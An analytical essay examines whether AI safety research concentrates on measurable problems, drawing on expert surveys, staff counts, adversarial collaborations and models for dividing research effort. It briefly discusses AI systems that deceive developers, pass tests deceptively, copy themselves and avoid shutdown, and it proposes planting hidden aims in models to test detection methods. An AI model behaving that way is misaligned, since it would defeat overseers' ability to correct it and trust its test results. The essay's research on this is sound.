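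The test is unfair to exploratory research, because nobody can write down a path to a discovery they don't expect. The third participant expected the most useful results to come from people who try something very simple, get a surprising result and investigate it. The participant also compared alignment to a mountain whose hardest stretch may look easy from far away.

Dictionary learning is a method for breaking a model's internal activity into recognisable features. Anthropic used one such feature to make a version of its chatbot Claude that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows that research meant to explain a model can also produce a way to change it. It is much weaker evidence that the same research will help align a superintelligence.

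A plan with clear steps can also leave out the hard problems. The critic mocked existing alignment plans by imagining a plan to colonise a planet around Proxima Centauri. Its two steps are to build a machine that goes really fast, then use it to go really fast toward Proxima Centauri. The planners could test their engine and truthfully report progress every year without asking how the ship would steer, slow down or keep its passengers alive.

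Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) describes a path for the style of research that Nanda's team adopted, which starts with using proxy tasks to quickly develop tools for purposes such as detecting hidden goals. If the tools failed to detect goals planted in a current model, that would count against this first part of the path. *Pragmatic interpretability* gives no comparable result that would count against the later part, in which the tools would have to work on systems much more capable than today's.

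Theorists also have trouble with this test. When asked how they get feedback from reality, the critic said they look at minds and think about them, mostly by introspection. They count careful philosophical and mathematical argument as introspection. The third participant replied that their own brain lied to them at every opportunity. If a theorist can't say what would show that a line of thought had failed, their path is no clearer than the interpretability researcher's.

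### Do people drop a measure that fails?

When researchers discover that a popular measure doesn't track the risk it was meant to, people who chose it because they cared about that risk should stop relying on it, while those who chose it for quick results have less reason to stop because it still provides them.

Google DeepMind's work on sparse autoencoders, a common tool for dictionary learning, is an encouraging example. In the title of a 2025 report listed by Arb Research, the company's interpretability team announced negative results for the method on "downstream tasks", meaning practical uses of the features, and said it was giving sparse autoencoder research lower priority. A team that only wanted publishable results could have kept publishing lists of interesting features.

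But a researcher can give up one convenient measure for another. The team moved toward proxy tasks on current models, which also give quick results. That move is equally consistent with a sincere search for methods that work and with a general attraction to measurable work, whatever the tool. Telling these apart would require seeing what the team does if the proxy tasks fail too, and whether it ever chooses a slower project because that project matters more.

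People may also disagree about whether a measure has failed. Unlike Freedman's cardiologists, AI safety researchers can't check a benchmark against deaths, so they have to compare its scores with a more immediate outcome, such as how a model behaves as an agent. A researcher who keeps using questionnaires to certify agents as safe should have an answer to Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's evidence that models behave differently as agents. That evidence doesn't concern the advice chatbots give, so researchers can reasonably keep using questionnaires to study that advice.

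Continued use does not always show bias either. A doctor may go on ordering a blood test that is wrong a third of the time because it is better than nothing, and a laboratory may repeat an old benchmark to compare new models with earlier ones. A more revealing test is whether people draw weaker conclusions from the measure than they used to. Another is how long different measures stay in use after somebody discredits them. If convenient measures last much longer than slow and expensive ones with equally serious faults, convenience is probably keeping them in use.

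### Does measurability predict effort across research areas?

The most direct test looks at many research areas at once. Someone rates each area for importance, tractability and measurability, counts the people working on it, and fits an equation such as

log(effort) = c + β·log(importance) + γ·log(tractability) + δ·measurability

Here c is a constant. In the square-root model, effort should be proportional to the square of the product of importance and tractability, so a well-run field would have β = γ = 2 and δ = 0. If δ is positive, then among areas with equal importance and tractability, the more measurable ones attract more people, as we would expect from a measurability bias. Sincere disagreement would scatter areas above and below the predicted numbers, because people would be following different estimates, but it would not systematically put more people in the measurable areas than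 predicted if the ratings fairly represented everyone's views.

The closest thing to the necessary ratings comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, divided technical safety and security research into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate them between December 2024 and March 2025. Fifty-three people rated at least one area. They used a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" to respond to two statements about each area:

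- Importance: solving its core challenges and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage.
- Tractability: about $10 million of extra investment over two years would lead to "significant, measurable advancements".

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to score each research area's promise out of 25. Research on forecasting which new abilities will emerge as models grow scored highest, at 21.25. Evaluations of whether AI could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons scored 20.22, evaluations of deception and related behaviour 20.19, and tools for monitoring AI agents 19.70. Nine of the top 15 areas concern evaluating, detecting or monitoring harm. Mathematical work on how neural networks learn came last.

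Eliciting latent knowledge, Wentworth's example of a hard problem, tied for 19th in importance but came 39th in promise, because respondents thought it less tractable. The pattern was stronger in security, where controlling access to a model and its interfaces scored 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability. *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, an agenda from the security company Irregular, similarly separates the most important priorities from the most cost-effective ones, and finds that many of the most important are among the hardest to carry out.

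Someone who works on evaluations can cite these ratings as evidence that experts consider the work both important and tractable. But the survey supports that defence only weakly, because O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited people who had written notable papers in each area and asked them to rate only areas they knew well. If researchers come to believe in whatever they work on, a crowded area will get high ratings because many researchers work in it. The survey was anonymous, so O'Brien and colleagues could not check whether respondents had favoured their own areas.

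The word "measurable" in the second statement is a more serious problem for this test. Suppose two areas are equally important and a year's work on each would achieve equally much, but only the first produces measurable results. Respondents might then give the first a 4 for tractability and the second a 2. If 80 people work on the first and 20 on the second, this split will match the model's ideal, because (4/2)² = 4. The ideal split is actually 50/50, but the test will miss the bias because the tractability ratings already contain it.

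The sample is also small. The top-ranked area's importance score comes from three people. O'Brien and colleagues dropped 29 areas with too few ratings, including every area under privacy, fairness, ethics and accountability. The harms that most concern Loi and colleagues are therefore largely missing from the ranking.

### Where safety researchers work

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* has the most detailed recent count of people. It estimates that 604 full-time equivalents were working at 67 active technical safety organisations in September 2025. Adding up the organisations in each category gives these totals:

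| Category | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous, mostly experimental | 190 | 31% |
| Interpretability | 122 | 20% |
| Evaluations | 100 | 17% |
| Safety of language models | 82 | 14% |
| Safety of reinforcement learning | 29 | 5% |
| AI security | 21 | 3% |
| Agent foundations | 8 | 1% |
| Ten smaller categories | 52 | 9% |

The count lists the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical work on agent foundations, which had ten people, as closed in 2024. Even including the four people listed under theoretical research, theorists make up only 2 percent of the count. This is consistent with the claim in *The Field of AI Alignment* that a large majority of the field works on easier problems, but it doesn't show why.

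The author assigned each organisation in the count to a single category, which distorts the shares. All 40 of Anthropic's people are counted under interpretability, although Arb Research lists 13 safety teams at the company and interpretability is only one of them. The author estimated staff numbers from team pages, LinkedIn and published work, and describes the final figures as intuitive guesses. Based on how much the author had raised earlier estimates, one commenter suggested that the current total might be too low by 50 to 100 percent. Another, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, said the center had about 18 technical safety staff, compared with 10 in the count.

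Interpretability's share of safety researchers also depends heavily on who counts as one. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people do what it calls iterative alignment, adjusting models until their outputs improve, mostly on teams that refine companies' models after the main training. If none of them are already among the 604, including them would lower interpretability's share from 20 percent to 11.

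Other counts use papers or research agendas instead of people. Interpretability made up about a third of the papers in *Whose Safety?*, a much larger share than it has of the people counted here. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) lists 24 research agendas that bear on the difficulty of specifying human values but only 6 that bear on corrigibility. An agenda can have one member or several hundred, so these figures are a poor measure of effort.

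Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Evals* (2025) lists 34 papers on evaluating capabilities in general and 6 on weapons of mass destruction, although weapons evaluations came second in O'Brien and colleagues' ranking. The gap might reflect a mismatch between effort and importance, or people who test models for dangerous biology might just publish less of what they find. The review's compilers admit that they mostly capture work that can already be written up as a paper, so their figures will tend to exaggerate any concentration on measurable problems.

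### A trial run with the existing data

Three categories in the staff count roughly match groups of areas in the survey, so the test can be tried in a very crude form. The table below averages the ratings for eight areas on evaluation, five on interpretability and two on agent foundations, then divides the three categories' 230 people according to the square-root model. One prediction uses the survey's scores as they are, so a 4 counts twice as much as a 2. The other subtracts the "neutral" score first, on the view that a respondent who neither agrees nor disagrees has given no reason to fund an area.

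| Category | Importance | Tractability | Actual people | Predicted, scores at face value | Predicted, neutral as zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 4.3 | 4.2 | 100 | 118 | 213 |
| Interpretability | 3.8 | 3.5 | 122 | 65 | 16 |
| Agent foundations | 3.6 | 3.1 | 8 | 47 | 1 |

Taken at face value, the respondents' scores imply that agent foundations has about a sixth of the people it should have, as Wentworth would expect. If a neutral answer counts as zero, the same scores imply that it has several times too many. The result depends almost entirely on how much more risk one area would remove than another, which a five-point scale of agreement doesn't measure.

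Measurability alone doesn't explain the results either. Evaluations probably give quicker and clearer results than interpretability, yet on both readings they have fewer people than predicted, while interpretability has more. Part of that surplus may come from counting all of Anthropic's people under interpretability. In any case, three categories are too few to estimate δ.

The existing data therefore can't show whether the field has a measurability bias, and a better study would need new data. Researchers could ask people to estimate what share of the total risk each area addresses, and how much of that risk another year's work would remove, whether or not anyone could measure the progress. Some of them should work outside the area they are rating. A separate group could rate how measurable progress is in each area. O'Brien and colleagues asked respondents which indicators would best show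 progress in each area, and the responses might be a useful start.

The study would also have to count individual researchers by what they work on, using the same list of areas as the ratings. It would have to analyse the optimists' and pessimists' ratings separately, because an area overcrowded by one group's estimates may be short of people by the other's.

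## Why the charge is hard to establish without a shared ranking of risks

Comparing researchers' work with their own estimates of risk would show whether they act on their views, but not whose views are right. To prove that people are searching in the wrong place, someone has to know what they would have found elsewhere, as economists did in one experiment.

### A search with known answers

*The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 180 people, mainly students, played an online game. Groups of five searched for gems in five mountains, each of which hid a topaz, a ruby or a diamond. The players knew that the chances of each gem were 60, 20 and 20 percent, and in one version the gems were worth 1, 6 and 11. The players took turns choosing a mountain, saw what the whole group had found, and then chose again. Each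 player earned the value of both choices, and any number of players could choose the same mountain without sharing the gem.

In some rounds the experimenters revealed one mountain's gem at the start. When that gem was a ruby, groups earned about 5 percent less than groups that started with no information, and they were 56 percent less likely to find a diamond if there was one. Revealing a topaz made no significant difference.

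The ruby was tempting enough to stop people exploring. An unknown mountain is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.2 × 11 = 4 on average. A player who takes the known ruby twice earns 12. If she explores alone, she can expect 4 from her first choice. She then has a 20 percent chance of having found a diamond and can otherwise return to the ruby, so her second choice is worth 0.2 × 11 + 0.8 × 6 = 7 on average. Her expected total is 11, so she does better by taking the ruby twice. But if four of the five players explored, everyone could use any diamond they found, and the average total per player would rise to about 13.4.

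Each player who chose the ruby did better by leaving the exploring to someone else, so the choice need not mean that they were put off by a hard problem or misjudged the odds. The effect weakened when only three players could profit from the same mountain and disappeared when only one could. AI safety researchers usually share what they learn, so they may have a similar reason to let others explore.

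Hoelzemann and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in research on the genetic causes of 3,864 diseases. Before 2000, scientists had found a moderately promising gene for some of these diseases and only weak candidates for others. A major breakthrough was later 16 percentage points less likely for the first group. Tangier disease, a rare condition that leaves people with very little HDL cholesterol, is an example. A 1982 study found a moderate link to one gene, which drew attention away from other candidates, and scientists did not identify the gene that causes the disease until 1999.

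Nobody knew which gene was the right one during the search, but the economists could judge the search afterwards because somebody eventually found it. In AI safety, no experimenter knows where the danger is, and researchers may not get the chance to judge their work in hindsight. Someone who says jailbreak testing distracts from greater risks is guessing how large those other risks are. Without that knowledge, the next best basis for the charge would be a ranking of risks that both the accuser and the accused accept.

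### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who disagreed about AI risk to try to find out why. This was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents try to state each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported the results in 2024 in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

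The 11 sceptics were nine *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and two experts in relevant fields. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and others who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, had recommended many of them. Over eight weeks, both groups read background material, argued online and met in pairs by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

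An *existential catastrophe* here means human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The medians were:

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance that AI kills more than 60% of people within a five-year period before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
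| Chance that AI outperforms people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Chance of extinction or other severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Even the small convergence in the first two rows owed little to the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after GPT-4 came out. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap well, since each group could summarise the other's arguments.

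The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, most of them questions whose answers would be known by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair, learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5 percent.

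An example with invented numbers shows why such questions are hard to find. Suppose a concerned person puts the risk at 20 percent and a sceptic puts it at 1 percent, a gap of 19 points. Both think there is a 25 percent chance that testers will find the dangerous ability. If testers find it, the estimates will rise to 26 and 4 percent, a gap of 22 points. If they don't, the estimates will fall to 18 and 0 percent, a gap of 18 points. Weighted by their probabilities, the two possible gaps average 19 points, the same as before the test.

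This holds for any question to which both people expect the same answer with the same probability. Learning the answer may change both their minds, but on average it can't bring them closer together. To narrow the gap on average, they need a question on which their predictions differ. In an earlier tournament run by the same institute, experts and superforecasters often agreed about AI's near future while disagreeing about extinction.

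Participants in adversarial collaborations do not often convert to the other side's view. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in them whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34 percent said yes, 24 percent said no, and 41 percent gave answers that amounted to "it's complicated".

The participants in the AI study were chosen because they disagreed, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much the field disagrees. They also estimated the total risk, whereas a streetlight accusation concerns how that risk is divided among its sources. Two people could put the total at 0.1 percent and 20 percent and still agree that half of it comes from hidden aims. But the two groups probably didn't agree about that division either. The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics' were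 about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power.

### How AI experts rank the risks

People who accept that AI might cause a catastrophe disagree about how. FAR AI's *Big Picture AI Safety* reports on interviews with 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven accepted, to some degree, the story of a misaligned AI that takes over the world, and two rejected it. One of the two, Alex Turner, thought an AI might take over, but only because a person had told it to. Nora Belrose put the chance of a takeover at about 1 percent and was more worried about permanent, extreme inequality, which she put at about 5 percent. Gillian Hadfield feared that AI systems that could not be trusted to follow rules would destroy people's confidence in banks, courts and other institutions.

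Nobody from MIRI took part, so the interviews probably understate the disagreement. They also predate 2025, and some of the 17 participants may have changed their minds since.

Seven interviewees expected the first human-level AI to resemble the language models of the time, and four expected something quite different. Two of the seven thought researchers should concentrate on language models regardless of how likely that path was, because nobody can study an AI that hasn't been invented. They compared this with watching out for a truck heading straight at you, even though heart disease is more likely to kill you.

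This argument openly favors searching under the lamp, which can be reasonable, as it was for the man with the lost wallet. But the comparison leaves out how long each danger takes to deal with. Someone who avoids the truck can still start exercising the next day, while a field that waits for the unfamiliar AI to appear may have no time left to deal with it.

The largest recent ranking is by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries assessed 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds. For each risk they knew well, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The worst level, catastrophe, meant, for example,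 more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if organisations and governments carried on as usual, but they did not clearly rank the risks. The top five had average severity scores between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5. These were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information.

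Saeri and colleagues also asked everyone to name the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8 percent of the experts choosing it. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5 percent. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth on this question but twentieth for severity.

A funder who accepted these results would still not know how to divide a budget. Suppose dangerous capabilities and false information are equally tractable. If importance is proportional to their severity scores (3.49 and 3.44), the square-root model puts 3 percent more people on dangerous capabilities than on false information. If importance is proportional to their chances of catastrophe (21.5 and 12.8 percent), the model puts nearly three times as many people there. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about tractability. O'Brien and colleagues did, but in a way that favoured measurable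 work.

The categories also don't separate the two sides of the dispute. "Dangerous capabilities" covers both an AI that helps a terrorist and an AI that deceives its developers to pursue its own aims. An optimist and a pessimist could both rank that category first and still disagree about whether anyone will notice the danger in advance.

### When everyone shares the bias

Even if experts all agreed on a ranking, they could be making the mistake that streetlight accusations describe. Experts need evidence to estimate a risk, and they have the most evidence about risks that are easy to study. If they rate those risks higher as a result, funders who follow the ratings will pay for more of the same research, and experts will draw on that research in the next survey.

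Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a visible danger and a hidden one are in fact equally likely, and that work on them is equally tractable. But everyone has seen experiments on the visible danger and thinks it is three times as likely as the hidden one. They all agree to split their work 90/10 in favor of the visible danger, although 50/50 would be best. Their work fits their threat models perfectly, so someone comparing the two would find nothing wrong.

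Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their scale may have worked like this. The experts may have found it easier to picture a cyberattack crossing the threshold for catastrophe than a gradual change in society, and focused on financial losses because these are easy to quantify. They disagreed most about how likely catastrophe was, especially for risks without historical precedents, such as misalignment.

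The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration were rarely persuaded by theoretical arguments but said they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities. This is a sensible way to avoid being fooled by a clever argument, but it also means they will keep rating a danger nobody can demonstrate as unlikely, whether or not it is real.

Research can also reduce concern about whatever it studies. If testers look for self-copying AI for years and never find it, people should worry about it less, while a risk that nobody tests for stays as frightening as before. So measurability could raise or lower risk estimates, and the effect may differ from one risk to another.

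Simulations by Dubova et al. (2021) suggest that a community of scientists can be confident without being right. The simulated scientists collected data, built theories and learned from one another. Some chose experiments to confirm their theories, others to refute them or to decide between rivals. These strategies led to "an illusion of epistemic success", in which the scientists thought they were doing well but did not end up with better theories of the world. Real scientists are more resourceful, and they sometimes come across unwelcome data by accident. But the result is still a reason to want some evidence that nobody used a theory to select.

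The genetics research had a small version of this problem. Hoelzemann and colleagues judged each gene by a score that depends partly on how many publications support its link to the disease, so a gene could score well partly because many people had studied it. They therefore checked the scores against patents and approved drugs, and found that higher-scoring genes had more of both. That check is more independent, although companies may also prefer to develop drugs for well-known genes.

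AI researchers could do something similar by planting faults. One team trains a model to pursue a hidden aim, and other teams try to find it. The first team knows the aim, just as the economists knew which mountain held the diamond. If popular tests keep missing planted faults that slower methods catch, researchers have evidence that the popular tests miss too much, without first having to agree about future risks. But researchers can plant only faults they have thought of.

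They could also estimate how many faults remain undiscovered with a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose one team finds 40 faults in a model and a second team, working independently, finds 30, with 12 faults on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30 percent, so it probably found about 30 percent of all the faults. If so, the model has roughly 100 faults, of which the teams have found 58.

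Now suppose both teams use the same kind of test, and 24 faults are on both lists. The same calculation gives a total of 50, of which the teams have found 46. They will think they have nearly finished, but their lists overlap so much only because they looked in the same place. The method therefore needs teams that search in very different ways, for example one that runs tests and another that investigates a random sample of real use. Even then, it can't count faults that neither team is able to detect.

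A funder could also award a few grants by lottery among competent proposals, including some in areas that experts rate low. If those projects found serious problems as often as the favoured ones, the ratings would be suspect. Scoring experts on short-term predictions would also help, but less, because most evidence about forecasters' accuracy covers periods of two years or less, as Rosenberg and colleagues note.

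### A deep disagreement or an ordinary one

All of these checks assume that the results would change people's minds. In a 1985 paper, the philosopher Robert Fogelin argued that in some disagreements they wouldn't. In an ordinary disagreement, the two sides share enough beliefs and ways of settling disputes for argument to make progress, even if they are stubborn. In a *deep disagreement*, they differ over the basic commitments from which they argue, so each side can answer every ordinary criticism and the dispute will continue. One of Fogelin's examples was abortion.

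The adversarial collaboration provides some evidence that the dispute about AI risk is deep. Both groups were informed, spent weeks on the question and understood each other, yet barely changed their views. Rosenberg and colleagues often traced the disagreement to differences that go beyond AI. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for less intelligent ones. The concerned group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics thought a poor guide to the future. Further argument may not resolve the dispute if the two groups disagree about what counts as a good reason.

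There is also a good case that the disagreement is ordinary. The two groups agreed that AI will probably surpass people by 2100, and their estimates of severe harm over the next thousand years were close. Both said that METR's findings would change their minds. The boundary between the groups was also unclear. At the start, the most worried sceptic put the risk of catastrophe at 3 percent and the least worried member of the concerned group put it at 4 percent, so they were closer to each other than to most of their own groups.

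According to *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Robert Aumann showed that perfectly rational people can't disagree if they have the same *priors* (the probabilities they hold before seeing the evidence) and know one another's current estimates and rationality. The participants did disagree, so if they were at all close to rational, their priors probably differed. Enough evidence can overcome such a difference, so it doesn't make a disagreement deep by itself.

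It may take a lot of evidence to bring the two groups to agreement. At the end of the project, the median sceptic gave odds of about 1 to 830 on catastrophe, and the median concerned participant gave odds of 1 to 4, about 208 times as high. Suppose an alarming test result is twice as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't. Each such result doubles everyone's odds. After eight independent results, the sceptic would put the probability of catastrophe at 24 percent and the concerned participant at 98 percent, and the gap between them would have grown from 20 percentage points to about 75. After 16, both would be above 98 percent.

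Reassuring results would bring the two participants into agreement sooner. If each result halved the odds, eight would lower the concerned participant's estimate to about 0.1 percent, close to the sceptic's. The two would eventually agree either way, although for a while each new warning might make them seem further apart.

The calculation depends on both participants interpreting each result in the same way. If the concerned participant thinks a model may have passed its tests either because it is safe or because it is deceptive, and the sceptic never takes deception seriously, the same result will change their views by different amounts. That would be closer to a deep disagreement. To check for this, someone could ask both participants before a test how likely each result would be if the danger were real and if it were not. Where their answers match, the disagreement is ordinary and evidence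 can narrow it.

Evidence could partly settle even the dispute about long theoretical arguments. People could collect old forecasts that depended on many steps and count how many came true. The two sides might then argue about which old forecasts resemble the arguments about AI, but that dispute would be narrower than the original one. On balance, the disagreement looks more ordinary than deep, though someone may have to divide the budget before it is settled.

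### Dividing the effort anyway

A funder can plan for several possibilities without deciding which is right. In 2023, Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* proposed a range of research to cover scenarios in which making AI safe is anywhere from easy to extremely difficult. In the optimistic scenario, existing methods such as RLHF are largely enough to align advanced AI. In the intermediate scenario, success takes substantial further work. In the pessimistic scenario, alignment is impossible in practice, and the main purpose of research is to recognise this and convince the world of it.

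The square-root model shows why such a compromise can be attractive. One person might put the chance of a visible danger at p = 0.75 and another at 0.2. A funder who gives their views equal weight will use the average, p = 0.475. If work on visible and hidden dangers is equally tractable, the best split is then 45% for visible dangers and 55% for hidden ones.

| Split (measurable/hard to measure) | Share of attainable value if p = 0.75 | Share of attainable value if p = 0.2 |
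|---|---|---|
| 90/10 | 100% | 54% |
| 45/55 | 87% | 88% |
| 6/94 | 54% | 100% |

Neither person would choose 45/55, but each would expect it to achieve nearly nine tenths of what their own favourite would. If either favourite were imposed, the other person would expect to lose almost half of what their own would achieve. The compromise loses so little because of diminishing returns. If a research programme achieved nothing until it had 60 people, 45/55 would be the worst choice in the table, because neither programme would achieve anything.

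The funder still has to choose the weights. With three quarters of the weight on the first person's view, the best split is 71/29, and with a quarter it is 21/79. The result also depends on whose views the funder includes, so a dispute about risk can easily turn into a dispute about whom to consult. If a third person with p = 0.05 joins and all three count equally, the average p falls to one third and the best split becomes 20/80.

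Some people would rather not use single probabilities. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI comes mostly from ignorance rather than chance. It gives the example of a six-sided die on which one side certainly has a star and three others might. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 and at most 4/6, and a decision-maker may need to know both figures.

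A funder could treat p in the same way and say only that it lies between 0.2 and 0.75. One reasonable rule is to choose the split with the highest worst-case share of the attainable value. That gives about 46/54, which achieves 88 percent at both ends of the range. The rule needs no weights, but its result depends heavily on where the range ends. If the lower end drops to 0.05, the split becomes 37/63, so a single extreme opinion can move nine researchers in a hundred.

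A portfolio can also be narrower than it sounds. Anthropic's scenarios differ in how hard alignment is, and it described its approach as "empirically-driven". The research it was most excited about included interpretability, better supervision and the study of how models generalise, all of which researchers can pursue with current models. Wentworth might reply that such a portfolio covers many scenarios but still searches only under the streetlight. Loi and colleagues, or Kulveit and colleagues, could object that the difficulty of alignment is the wrong thing to vary, because the main dangers they describe could arrive even if alignment were easy.

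In practice nobody sets the weights for the whole field. Suppose an optimist with p = 0.75 controls 80 of the 100 researchers, a pessimist with p = 0.2 controls the other 20, and each tries to bring the total allocation as close as possible to their own ideal. The optimist puts all 80 on measurable work and the pessimist puts all 20 on the rest. The resulting 80/20 split achieves 99 percent of what is possible by the optimist's estimate, but only 65 percent by the pessimist's. The number of researchers each controls determines this split, without either having to persuade the other.

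AI companies employ many of the people who do this work and have a motive to favour convenient views of the risk, so others have reason to want a say in how the risks are weighted. The experts Saeri and colleagues consulted thought AI's users and the general public were the most exposed to its risks, and these groups have little influence over how companies divide their research staff.
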